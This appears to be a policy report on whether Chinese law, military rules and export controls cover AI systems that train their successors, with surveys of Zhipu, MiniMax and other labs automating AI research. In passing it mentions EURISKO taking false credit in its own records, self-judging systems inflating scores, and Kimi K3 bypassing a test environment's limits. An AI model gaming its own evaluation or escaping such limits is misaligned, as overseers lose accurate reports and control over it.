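Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between civilian and military institutions. Xi Jinping raised it to a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and since 2017 he has chaired a party commission that directs it. The policy does not give companies a legal status. Which regulations apply to a company depends on who owns it, who supervises it and whose network it uses, and selling to the army is not enough to bring it under military regulations.

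| Participant | Example | Supervisor | Main rules for its AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military institute | Academy of Military Sciences | Central Military Commission | Military regulations; perhaps the 2023 ethics measures |
| Defence state enterprise | Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) | State Council agencies | Civilian data laws and ethics review, plus secrecy rules and weapons licences |
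| Civilian university or company with a defence contract | Beihang University | A ministry or local government | The same civilian rules, plus secrecy rules and contract terms for the military part |
| Civilian state laboratory | Shanghai AI Laboratory | A ministry or local government | Civilian rules only, unless it accepts military work |

State-owned defence enterprises build weapons, but they are still companies. A joint regulation of the State Council and the Central Military Commission, in force since 2008, requires companies to hold a licence to research or produce listed weapons and equipment, so the two bodies can regulate contractors jointly. But the licence concerns a company's fitness to make a listed product, and a general-purpose model that writes training code is not obviously a weapon.

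The state's most visible control over these enterprises has been criminal law and party discipline. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, a newsletter on the Chinese military, describe the case of Tan Ruisong, a former chairman of AVIC. In March 2026 a court gave Tan a suspended death sentence for offences that included bribery, insider trading and disclosing confidential information over a long period. A defence executive can face severe punishment for leaking a secret project, but there is no comparable punishment for running one with too little human direction.

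Individual scientists do not fit neatly into the four groups. Morris and colleagues report that in the same month, the Chinese Academy of Engineering removed three members who had worked on radar, nuclear engineering and missile guidance. The profile of Yang Wei, chief designer of the J-20 fighter, disappeared from the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both academies are civilian bodies that co-issued the 2023 ethics measures.

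### One project, from a university to a military customer

Suppose a professor at a civilian university has a government grant to build AI agents that train small models, each of which helps train the next. The project never offers a service to the public, so the Generative AI Measures never apply. At first, the data laws and the ethics review measures apply in full.

A year later a military institute offers money and joins the project. The professor should report this to the university's ethics committee, because a military customer may well change the ethical risks.

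The 2023 ethics measures do not mention the military, but Article 21 allows the lead institution in a joint project to arrange for the partners to recognize each other's ethics reviews. When a university works with a military institute, the university's committee probably stays in charge if the university leads. If the institute leads, the university could accept the institute's review, and no civilian would necessarily examine the work in detail.

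Once the project becomes classified, the university still operates its cluster and must follow secrecy rules as well as the Cybersecurity Law. Its ethics committee also keeps its powers, since the measures require committees to have procedures for handling secrets and forbid members to disclose them. In practice, the committee would be harder to run because its members from outside the university could not read the file without permission to see secret material.

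Finally, the military institute copies the agents and the latest model to its own network and continues the research there. The commission then regulates the network and the data. The university's committee cannot inspect the new machines, and a civilian regulator would have no clear right to the logs. If the university keeps a copy, that copy remains under civilian law, so the same agents would be doing the same research in both places, with civilian oversight only at the university.

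### The military's part in the ethics measures

The commission's science and technology committee co-issued the 2023 ethics measures, which is the strongest reason to think a civilian rule might reach military research. Its participation suggests that the drafters wanted the measures to have some effect in the armed forces. Article 4 makes research institutions, "among others", responsible for review and does not exclude military ones.

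The clause on secrets in Article 3 fits this interpretation. In CSET's translation, it requires secret matters to be handled lawfully but does not exempt them from review. This wording and the confidentiality duties on committee members and outside experts imply that some secret projects would go through review.

However, the measures rely on civilian agencies. Under Article 52, the ministries that organize second reviews are those of the State Council, so a military institute with a listed project has no obvious place to apply. It would also be odd to register a classified programme in the science ministry's database of listed projects. Violations go to the next higher supervising body, which for a military institute would presumably be its own superiors.

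An AI system that selects targets fits the re-examination list's entry on highly autonomous decision-making better than almost any civilian system, and the list has no exception for weapons. Either defence developers should be applying for second reviews, or everyone involved understands that the list does not apply to them. There is no public case of a defence developer applying.

The science law that the 2023 measures are based on also leaves further matters of defence science to the State Council and the commission. Measures signed by one of the commission's committees have less force than a regulation issued by the commission itself. The measures may well state a principle the military accepts, but they give no one outside the military a way to enforce it.

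SESEC lists ten bodies that issued the 2026 measures on AI, and none is military. The Central Military Commission's committee, which was on the 2023 list, is missing, but so are two civilian bodies, the academies of engineering and social sciences. The state planning agency, the central bank and the CAC are new to the list. The change looks more like a shift from the science system to economic and internet regulators than a deliberate decision to exempt the army.

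The 2026 measures apply to AI research in mainland China in general terms, but they lack the one signature that might have extended them to the armed forces. Its absence weakens the case that they cover military research. The 2023 measures still govern whatever the 2026 measures do not, so a military AI project is more likely to fall under the older, less specific text.

### Military use of commercial models

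Procurement records give the broadest view of what the military buys. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. Some 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. Of the 338 that won two or more, about three quarters were companies outside the traditional defence sector that reported no state ownership. The contracts cover many kinds of AI, so these figures show how far the supplier base extends into civilian industry but do not measure how many language models the military bought.

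Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier that year, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour. An American official had also told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the military and the defence industry, but Reuters could not verify the count.

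A tender records what a buyer wants, but the product may never be delivered or may not work. A tender also shows little about the developer's role. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so a military institute or its contractor could use them without a contract with DeepSeek, and even without the company knowing.

None of this evidence concerns the training of a leading model, which takes far more data and computing than adapting an existing one. In 2024 Reuters described ChatBIT, a military assistant that Chinese researchers, some at the Academy of Military Sciences, had built on Meta's open Llama model. They used about 100,000 records of military dialogue, whereas developers train leading models on trillions of words.

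The military's interest in commercial models suggests that it does not have better ones of its own, but this is weak evidence. A secret programme would not advertise in public tenders, and an army might use DeepSeek for paperwork while one institute trained something stronger. For successor training, it matters more in practice that an institute could download a capable open-weight model and continue training it on a cluster for military use. The original developer's duties on training data and content would not pass to the institute.

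### What China has said about military AI

China's main statement on the subject is a position paper on regulating military applications of AI, which it presented to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. The zh-ai-community index dates the paper to 14 December 2021. In it, China urges countries to keep weapon systems under human control, hold people ultimately responsible and avoid using AI to pursue absolute military advantage. China also calls for self-restraint in AI research and development, which comes closer to addressing successor training than most diplomatic language on the military does. But it leaves each government to restrain itself and proposes no limit on any type of experiment.

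A 2022 Chinese working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons describes "unacceptable" weapons by five features: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. The last feature resembles the worry about self-improving AI. However, the paper lists the five features together, so a weapon that can be switched off could fall outside the description however much it learned. The description also doesn't cover a model that trains its successor in a laboratory, because such a model is not a weapon.

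The defence ministry again raised human control on 11 March 2026, when asked about American use of AI in operations related to Venezuela and Iran. It warned that excessive reliance on AI in lethal decisions could weaken accountability. Morris and colleagues call this criticism hypocritical, because Chinese military writers treat AI as central to "intelligentized" warfare and want it to help commanders observe, decide and act faster than an enemy.

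The charge is only partly fair. According to the same newsletter, those writers also insist on human supervision. Some warn of a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors or opaque decisions destroy officers' trust in AI and undermine command. An army can want both faster machines and human control over them, but these aims conflict when the demand for speed leaves a supervisor too little time to judge. Neither the ministry's statement nor the military articles specify how much time is enough.

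In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

Treasury Secretary Bessent described the agreement on military decisions in two different ways in one sentence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone's choice of route, while the second might cover only the launch of a large operation. Bessent repeated the narrower version later in the interview.

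China's official account contains neither version. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua's report attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for carrying out what their leaders had settled, and that plan could eventually supply details. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

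Even the broadest of these promises concerns the use of force. A successor run, in which agents choose data, write code and test models, involves no use of force. A military institute could automate all of that work and still keep a human in charge of every strike. Xi's phrase about human control is general enough to include research, but China would need a domestic rule to turn it into specific requirements for an institute.

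### The military run

If a military institute trains the successor model on its own cluster, no civilian regulator has clear power to examine or stop the work. The commission's rules govern the network and the data. The 2023 ethics measures may apply in principle, but the only likely reviewers are the institute's own committee and superiors. If the new model then trains another, no published rule requires anyone to report it.

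A private contractor that does military research on its own machines is still a network operator under the Cybersecurity Law and needs ethics approval on the same terms as for a civilian project. Secrecy would make these duties hard to enforce, because a local official may not be allowed to know what the company's computing cluster is for. The company could also avoid most of them by sending its engineers to work on the military's machines. Methods they learned there might later improve the company's commercial models, if the secrecy rules allowed it.

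On one view, the absence of a published rule is good evidence that the military run has no limits, though it is not proof. China's civilian agencies have written detailed rules on chatbots, AI companions and labels but have set no limit on successor training, so it would be surprising if the armed forces, which prize speed and have a rival to match, had set one. There is no hint of such a limit in military writing on AI.

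The opposite view is that the military's own rules and procedures restrain its AI research. The commission need not publish its regulations, so outsiders may never see the rules that Articles 54 and 79 presuppose. An institute also needs approval for its budget, chips and staff, so a large training run could hardly happen without a senior officer's consent. Officers also have reasons to distrust a system that nobody can explain, as the warnings about the Tacitus Trap show.

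Some internal controls almost certainly exist, but there is no evidence that any of them addresses the training of successor models. An officer could approve a project's budget and confirm that a weapon obeys commands without asking how much of the research AI agents did or how capable the next model might become. A published military regulation, or contract terms requiring a person to approve each new round of training, would help resolve the matter, but neither has appeared.

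## Chinese work on AI that trains its successors

Chinese companies and state-backed institutes are already automating parts of the work of building AI models. None has shown an AI system doing most of that work for a full-scale successor, though Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has raised money to try. The gaps in Chinese law therefore affect work that is already happening, but most of it is less automated than the four test runs.

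### The five-level paper

In September 2026, 35 researchers published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap for AI that directs its own improvement and builds its successors. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), the researchers include staff of ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. 凤凰网's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026) adds Shanghai Jiao Tong University. ByteDance is a private company, the two universities are public and the laboratory is state-backed. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* cites the rising financial and computing costs of developing advanced models as one motive.

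The paper sorts self-improving AI into five levels. At each level, the AI takes over a decision that people make at the level below.

| Level | What the AI does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades | Which upgrades to make |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and chooses how to fix them | What it learns next |
| 3 | Chooses what it learns next | How it adapts after deployment |
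| 4 | Adapts itself after deployment | How the improvement process works |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process | Goals, evaluations, access to resources and release |

Under the roadmap, people can still set objectives, protect the tests from tampering, control resources and veto a release, even at Level 5. This division of work is sensible, but a developer would have to choose to keep those powers and assign them to people able to use them.

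The researchers also classified 491 existing papers, placing 75.4 percent at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9 percent, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. A summary in 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026) instead places most current work at Levels 2 and 3. Either way, AI that redesigns its own improvement process is rare in the research. The Level 5 papers do not show that the process keeps working, and sustaining gains across several generations of models remains an open problem.

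The levels measure who makes the decisions, so they indicate little about the size of a project. A small program that rewrites its own search method could reach Level 5 without training a model, while agents that carried out every step of a huge training run following a human design might stay at Level 1. A regulator could use the scale to assess who controls a project, but would also need to know how much computing power it used and how capable the resulting model was.

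The researchers see coding as the clearest route to self-improvement, because tests quickly show whether a change to software works. Feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive. The company projects of 2026 fit this pattern.

### Zhipu's "fully self-training" model

Zhipu has the most explicit plan. It raised around US$5 billion in September 2026, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026). *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, says that about 60 percent of the net proceeds, or HK$23.5 billion, will go to the next GLM model, a "fully self-training" system, and computing infrastructure. Part of that sum will pay for computing that an ordinary model would also need, so Chinese coverage overstates the plan by treating all of it as a bet on recursive self-improvement.

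Zhipu's stock exchange announcement defines full self-training as training the next GLM model in environments that the previous one built. It has three parts:

- Models generate training data by playing against each other. Rules, tests, other models and human spot checks then filter the results.
- Agents turn real tasks into exercises, write the tests for them and check that each exercise has a solution.
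- The model helps to optimize the software that trains and runs it.

On a results call in late August, managers described a broader aim of having the model run its own training from start to finish. According to 凤凰网's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026), they said the hardest question was whether a model could judge itself, decide when to stop training and correct its own mistakes. The article concludes that no company can yet claim to have achieved full self-training.

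Zhipu has already automated some of this. According to SiliconANGLE, AI agents helped train GLM-5.3 by building practice environments based on real software projects and writing programming exercises for them. A separate "judge agent" checked that the exercises could be solved, and automated pipelines produced the reward signals that guide learning. This is the part of Zhipu's work closest to AI training its successors, because AI systems made some of the material a new model learned from. It is unclear how much the exercises improved GLM-5.3.

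The company's best measured result is for a different job, serving a finished model to users. On 17 September its founder Tang Jie reported that GLM-5.3-Flash had gone from its first run on Chinese-made chips to handling all its production traffic in two weeks. The cluster had more than 100,000 of these chips, and its throughput, the amount it processed in a given time, rose 3.2-fold. An agent running on GLM-5.3 did most of the work, according to Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰* (2026).

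The agent often got stuck because it could not tell why a change had made things worse, and seldom because it could not write code. A benchmark might show that throughput had fallen by 20 percent, but it took hours to run and did not locate the fault. Engineers therefore gave the agent quick, local checks that showed whether a calculation was correct, where the time went and which option was faster under which conditions.

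凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) reports that the agent then traced a rounding error that grew as the input got longer. It also found a scheduling fault, and fixing it cut the overhead of one type of data transfer from more than 30 percent to less than 1 percent. A third change made a routine 1.71 times faster by removing a calculation it had been repeating four times.

People still set the goals, built the checks and reviewed every high-risk change. Tang said that Zhipu remained far from recursive self-improvement, although "the smallest loop" already existed. That is a fair description, because the 3.2-fold gain is measured from a first attempt on unfamiliar hardware, where large improvements are easiest to find, and no one has published a comparison with the same engineers working without the agent. The link to successor training is also indirect. Tang argues that each task the agent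 completes, together with its checks, can be used to train the agent's successor.

GLM-5.3-Flash is a public product with downloadable weights. Before launch, Zhipu tested it on two outside platforms under the name Ox-Alpha, where it processed more than 62 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in six days. The planned self-training model would be in a similar position if Zhipu put it on sale, but work on it is internal for now. Zhipu is not known to have disclosed an ethics review, or any filing of the research stage, for either project. The lack of disclosure does not show that the company skipped a required step, since a committee may have reviewed the work privately.

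### Other companies and a state-backed institute

Several other Chinese developers have used AI to write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. Faster kernels make models cheaper to run. SendTech Times' *China’s AI Labs Turn Self-Improving Models Into A Chip-Efficiency Test* collects three examples:

- Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University built an agent that writes kernels for Nvidia chips, and reported that it beat existing automated methods.
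- MiniMax said its M3 model optimized a production kernel in about 24 hours, a job that would take a human team up to two weeks.
- Alibaba's Qwen team said Qwen3.7-Max optimized a kernel for the company's own processor in about 35 hours, ten times faster than the alternative.

The developers reported these figures themselves, for narrow tasks in which people chose the goal and there was a clear test of success. The figures show that AI can do some skilled engineering work quickly, but none of the three systems designed or trained a successor.

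MiniMax has also automated its ordinary programming. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that the company claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its newly committed code. The figure does not show how much AI contributed to decisions about what to build. At Kuaishou, a short-video company, agents help propose changes, write the code and compare old and new versions on the live service.

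The closest public example of a run at a state laboratory comes from the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute. In September 2025 it described what it called a "self-evolving closed loop", a system that records how agents use tools and feeds those records back into model training. It also claimed that the system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. That number does not show whether any of the designs would improve a leading model, and it is unclear how much of the work people directed.

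There is no good basis for crediting Tencent with either a self-training plan or a measured result. 凤凰网's article on Zhipu's financing lists Tencent with ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek among companies exploring automated training, and reports that many results in this field are already in use, but it names no Tencent project. Qian describes Tencent as having invested more heavily in world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action.

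MiniMax's coding work and the kernel projects improved the developers' own tools, while the Shanghai institute's project had state backing. None of these developers is known to have disclosed an ethics review or a filing for the research itself. The Shanghai project and MiniMax's coding claim predate the 2026 ethics measures, so any duty to seek review would have come from the more general 2023 measures.

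Regulators could also overlook such projects because of how developers describe them. Qian points out that neither MiniMax nor the Shanghai institute used the term "recursive self-improvement". The institute presented its work as research on agents that served the state's targets for AI adoption, and MiniMax wrote of "infinite agent scaling". Qian doubts that they were hiding anything, since automated coding is useful whatever a company believes about its long-term effects. But a reporting duty based on a project's label would miss both projects, so officials would have to ask what the agents did.

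But officials have heard about the broader aim. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, spoke to policymakers and investors at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum. Luo predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and said there was already an "implementable and actionable path" to it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). SendTech Times adds that Luo had shortened an earlier forecast of three to five years to one or two. Luo's forecast, like Zhipu's plan, was a statement of where the work might go.

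### How scarce chips affect the incentive

Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips than their American rivals, so software that gets more out of each chip is valuable to them. 华尔街见闻's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* reports that the Chinese chips in Zhipu's project were short of memory and had slow connections between them. Some kernels were missing, and engineers had to work out much of what documentation would normally tell them. The team saved memory by repeating some calculations and storing some data at lower precision. By the end, Zhipu said, the cost of generating text was close to that on mainstream Nvidia hardware. An agent that can do this work eases an immediate shortage, even if it never trains a successor.

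The chip shortage can also discourage the more ambitious form of automation, because agents that test research ideas by training models need chips for every test. Qian argues that if automated coding were the main route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, the shortage would be a central bottleneck for Chinese companies. This gives them a reason to prefer other theories of how AGI will arrive. Many Chinese researchers expect AGI to require robots that learn by acting in the physical world, where China's manufacturing industry would be an advantage. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has argued that an AI cannot complete the self-improvement loop on static data alone. Progress through robots would probably be slower, because physical experiments take longer than software tests.

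A chip shortage encourages kernel optimization, which uses few chips and can save many, but it holds back full successor runs, which need a large cluster from the start. If China's chip supply improved, developers would have less need to save computing, but more of them would have enough chips to let agents train large models.

The evidence that scarcity drives the current projects is circumstantial. American developers want faster kernels too, and OpenAI includes kernel optimization in its tests of whether a model can help improve AI. Zhipu told investors in September that conditions for obtaining good computing resources were relatively favourable. The company also plans to buy and rent more computing power, which shows that it does not expect automation to replace chips.

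### Doubts and warnings in China

Some Chinese researchers doubt that recursive self-improvement has begun. Zhao Zhimin, a member of the learning community Datawhale, reviewed the field in 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026). Zhao found that AI systems can now improve themselves within fixed limits, but found no public evidence that an improved system is better at making the next improvement. Xu Weixian, an undergraduate AI researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has warned that AI may be producing ideas faster without showing that those ideas solve anything important.

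Zhao's larger worry is that a system that judges its own changes can learn to raise its score without getting better. EURISKO, a self-improving program from 1981, learned to take false credit for discoveries in its own records. Zhao recommends keeping the tests and permissions outside the system's control. The same advice would apply equally to a company's private cluster and a public product.

Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, and Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI development strategy, question whether China should pursue AGI at all. Both argue that practical uses of AI matter more for the country. Their objection is more about priorities than danger, and a company could accept it and still automate its research to cut costs.

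Some of the people who build the models have warned of danger. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*, reports that Tang calls recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI but says it would create new risks for human oversight. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes the behaviour of agents as potentially "untrustworthy".

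Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, drew a different conclusion from the same debate, suggesting that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies describe. Thorbecke calls acceleration the wrong answer for both China and the United States. Xu's premise is also doubtful, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 has already bypassed the limits of a test environment.

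## Two precedents for direct state control: gene editing and the Manus sale

The Chinese government can act against research or a company even where no rule on public services applies. After a scientist edited the genes of human embryos in 2018, China's legislature passed laws that punish some research of this kind and require permission for more of it. In 2026, officials used foreign investment rules to reverse the American company Meta's completed purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer founded in China.

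### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. In 2003 the health ministry had banned gene editing for reproduction, but the ban carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui and two colleagues with practising medicine illegally, since none of them was a qualified doctor. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. It also found that the team had forged an ethics review certificate.

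The charge worked because the defendants were not licensed doctors. It would have been much harder to use against a licensed fertility doctor who had done the same thing.

The legislature closed this gap with an amendment to the Criminal Law, in force since 1 March 2021. Implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal is now a crime in serious cases. The gravest cases carry three to seven years in prison, the range that the South China Morning Post's *Legal experts urge people to take new Chinese biosecurity law seriously* gives for illegal human genetic engineering. The offence requires implantation, so a scientist who edits an embryo in a dish and then destroys it has not committed it. Like a release trigger, the offence applies when the work leaves the laboratory.

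### The Biosecurity Law

The Biosecurity Law, which took effect six weeks later, applies at a much earlier stage of research. It divides biotechnology research and development into high, medium and low risk. Article 38 (China Daily, *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2020) allows only legally established organizations in China to carry out high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must first obtain approval or file a record with the authorities. They must also assess the risks and prepare risk-control and emergency plans. These duties are the same whether a laboratory is about to sell a treatment or has no product, no patients and no plan to publish.

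China's biosecurity law forbids some research outright. China Justice Observer, a legal information site, summarizes Article 34 as a ban on biotechnology work that endangers public health, biological resources or ecosystems. Clinical research on new biomedical technology also needs ethics review, and the 2023 ethics measures include work on human germ cells in the list of research that requires re-examination. Lew writes in *Legal experts urge people to take new Chinese biosecurity law seriously* that breaches of the biosecurity law can lead to jail or penalties of up to 10 million yuan.

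This is stricter than the ethics review of AI, where developers approve most of their own projects, but it still depends partly on researchers' honesty. Article 37 requires them to classify the risk of their own work and watch for changes, so a laboratory that wrongly classed a dangerous project as low risk could avoid both approval and filing. The law partly compensates by letting anyone report conduct that harms biosecurity and requiring the department that receives the report to deal with it promptly, according to LexisNexis China's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024).

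Training an AI model is not biotechnology, so none of this applies to a successor run. The law does show that China's legislature is willing to regulate research before it produces anything. But the gene-editing scandal alone was not enough to get the law passed. Legislators first read a draft in October 2019, and the Covid-19 pandemic then made the subject urgent. The law took effect nearly two and a half years after He Jiankui's announcement.

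The armed forces have a role in this system but are not subject to civilian regulators. CGTN (2021), a state broadcaster, reports that the national coordination body for biosecurity includes military agencies alongside the health, agriculture and science departments. In an emergency, troops take part on the orders of the Central Military Commission. Article 87 leaves the commission to make separate rules for the armed forces' own biosecurity activities, following the law's principles. The Data Security Law treats military data in almost the same way. An AI law modelled on the biosecurity law could therefore cover a company's successor run but leave the military to supervise its own institutes, unless the drafters departed from this pattern.

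### The order to unwind the Manus sale

Manus is an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks such as market research and coding. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in mid-2025. On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The press estimated the price at more than US$2 billion.

On 27 April 2026 an office of the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it. The decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm O'Melveny. The firm describes the decision as the first time China had used its foreign investment security review to unwind a completed deal.

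Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, written from the perspective of a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces the legal basis to three instruments, none of them an AI law. The National Security Law provides for security reviews of foreign investment. The Foreign Investment Law defines such investment to include activity that a foreign investor conducts in China "directly or indirectly". The security review measures, in force since 2021, cover deals in which a foreign buyer gains actual control of a business in a field such as key technologies. If the review office finds that a deal affects national security, it prohibits the deal, and the parties must undo it if they have already completed it. The parties cannot appeal within the government or in court.

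"Control" is also a broad term. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that a minority investor can have control if it can materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Officials can call in a deal for review even if nobody reported it to them.

How these rules applied to a sale between an American buyer and a Singaporean company is harder to explain. The order referred to the Manus "project" and did not name a legal entity. Chambers suggests that officials saw one continuous project whose research, founders and early engineers came from China, regardless of where the company was registered. The founder still held 28 percent of a Beijing company, where engineers had built an early version of Manus. Chambers presents this as a plausible reconstruction, but the order gave no reasons that could confirm it. Without those reasons, other companies also have to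 guess how much of a connection to China is enough for the rules to apply.

Officials may also have had informal leverage. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that two Manus executives had been advised not to leave China. According to Chambers, this was guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and the commerce ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

On 8 January, ten days after Manus's announcement, the commerce ministry said it would assess the deal under rules on exports, data and investment. The government prohibited the sale less than four months after it became public. According to Zhou, the three stages of a security review can take 105 working days, so officials could act this quickly without rushing the normal procedure.

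Reversing the deal took longer than blocking it. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. Manus told its users about the separation in August. Chambers doubts that such a business can ever fully return to its earlier state, because the companies had already shared data and merged teams. A late order to end a successor run would face a similar difficulty, because the developer could delete the new model's weights but its staff would still know which methods had worked.

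The order concerned who could own Manus and set no published limit on what the company could build. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reported that its parent company raised more than US$500 million in October from investors including Tencent. If a Chinese company uses Chinese money to train a successor to its own model, the investment office has no transaction to review. The case is good evidence that the state can make an AI company comply, but the power it used would not apply to most successor runs.

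### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November. The commerce ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), also requires exporters to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad. This requirement covers exports already under way and applies from 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect.

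Three kinds of transaction trigger registration: transferring ownership of the technology abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and changing the technology's owner or actual controller to a foreign party. The third would cover a sale like the Manus one. The exporter must state the technology's recipient, destination, purpose and expected price.

Under the current catalogue, it is unclear whether the state could have stopped Manus on export grounds. Chambers points out that the existing entry on speech technology and AI interfaces covers only those designed for Chinese and minority languages. The draft is much broader. 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in a Chinese magazine, reports thresholds that include the following:

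- A large model's core technology is restricted if the model used at least 10^26 operations of computing, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or ranks among the world's ten most capable.
- Agent technology is restricted if it can reliably break a task into 20 or more steps, coordinate at least 60 agents at once or choose accurately among 200 or more outside tools.
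- Several technologies for linking and managing clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips are also restricted.

These thresholds are based on size and ability, which most Chinese AI rules don't cover, and an automated run to build a successor model might well exceed several of them. But the developer would need permission only to send the technology out of China. The commerce ministry told Xinhua that the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Selling access to a model through an API does not count, nor does using the model within China to build the next one.

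The draft also excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Companies that publish AI technology as open source, run their own computing centres abroad or do joint research with foreign resources could get automatic permits. A Chinese company could therefore move the training of a successor model to its own data centre overseas with little delay. The ministry would know about the transfer, but China's ethics measures would not cover the training there.

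*“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a state-media commentary by 玉渊谭天, reports that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing by 23 October. The sample is small and the source is friendly to the government, but the report suggests that ministries can obtain information from AI companies within days and without a new statute.

The commerce ministry said the controls were partly for safety, to prevent misuse and ensure "that AI remains under human control", in a statement quoted in PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security* (2026). Their design better fits a second aim, keeping valuable technology in China, because keeping a model in the country does not make it safer if it escapes its developer's control. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign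 access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Officials evidently pay attention to models that the public cannot use, at least as assets to protect.

### When officials choose to act

Chinese regulators often enforce rules in campaigns. They may leave a power almost unused for years, then apply it hard once the leadership makes the subject a priority. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and had its app removed from Chinese app stores. A year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan under the general laws on networks, data and personal information. The Manus order fits this pattern, since the security review measures had been in force for five years before officials used them to undo a completed deal.

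This discretion helps officials control a technology that changes quickly. They can call in a company's managers without first defining automated successor training. The threat of sudden action may also make companies cautious about work that the law permits. However, a developer cannot tell in advance which projects will cause trouble, and a company with good political connections may reasonably expect more tolerance than its rivals.

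Officials must also know about the work. He Jiankui and Manus both made public announcements, though He Jiankui's came after the children had been born. A company might carry out an internal successor run without announcing or filing anything. Officials might learn of a very large run from chip purchases, electricity use or an employee's complaint, but none of these would reliably show that AI agents were doing the research.

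To intervene, officials must both know about the work and want it to stop. Gene-edited babies embarrassed China abroad and gave it no strategic benefit. The Manus sale would have handed a Chinese success to an American rival, and officials blocked it out of an interest in national capability. Successor training could make Chinese AI stronger, so the same interest could lead them to protect this training. No Chinese agency has publicly objected to Zhipu's self-training plan.

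## The proposed AI law and other routes to a rule on successor training

China could use a general AI law to regulate AI that trains its successors, but so far the government has promised only to speed up work on the law. It has not published a bill or said when it will, and it has not mentioned such training in its announcements about the law. Existing agencies could probably act sooner by adding such training to the re-examination list, writing a mandatory standard or making developers report large training runs.

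### What the government has promised

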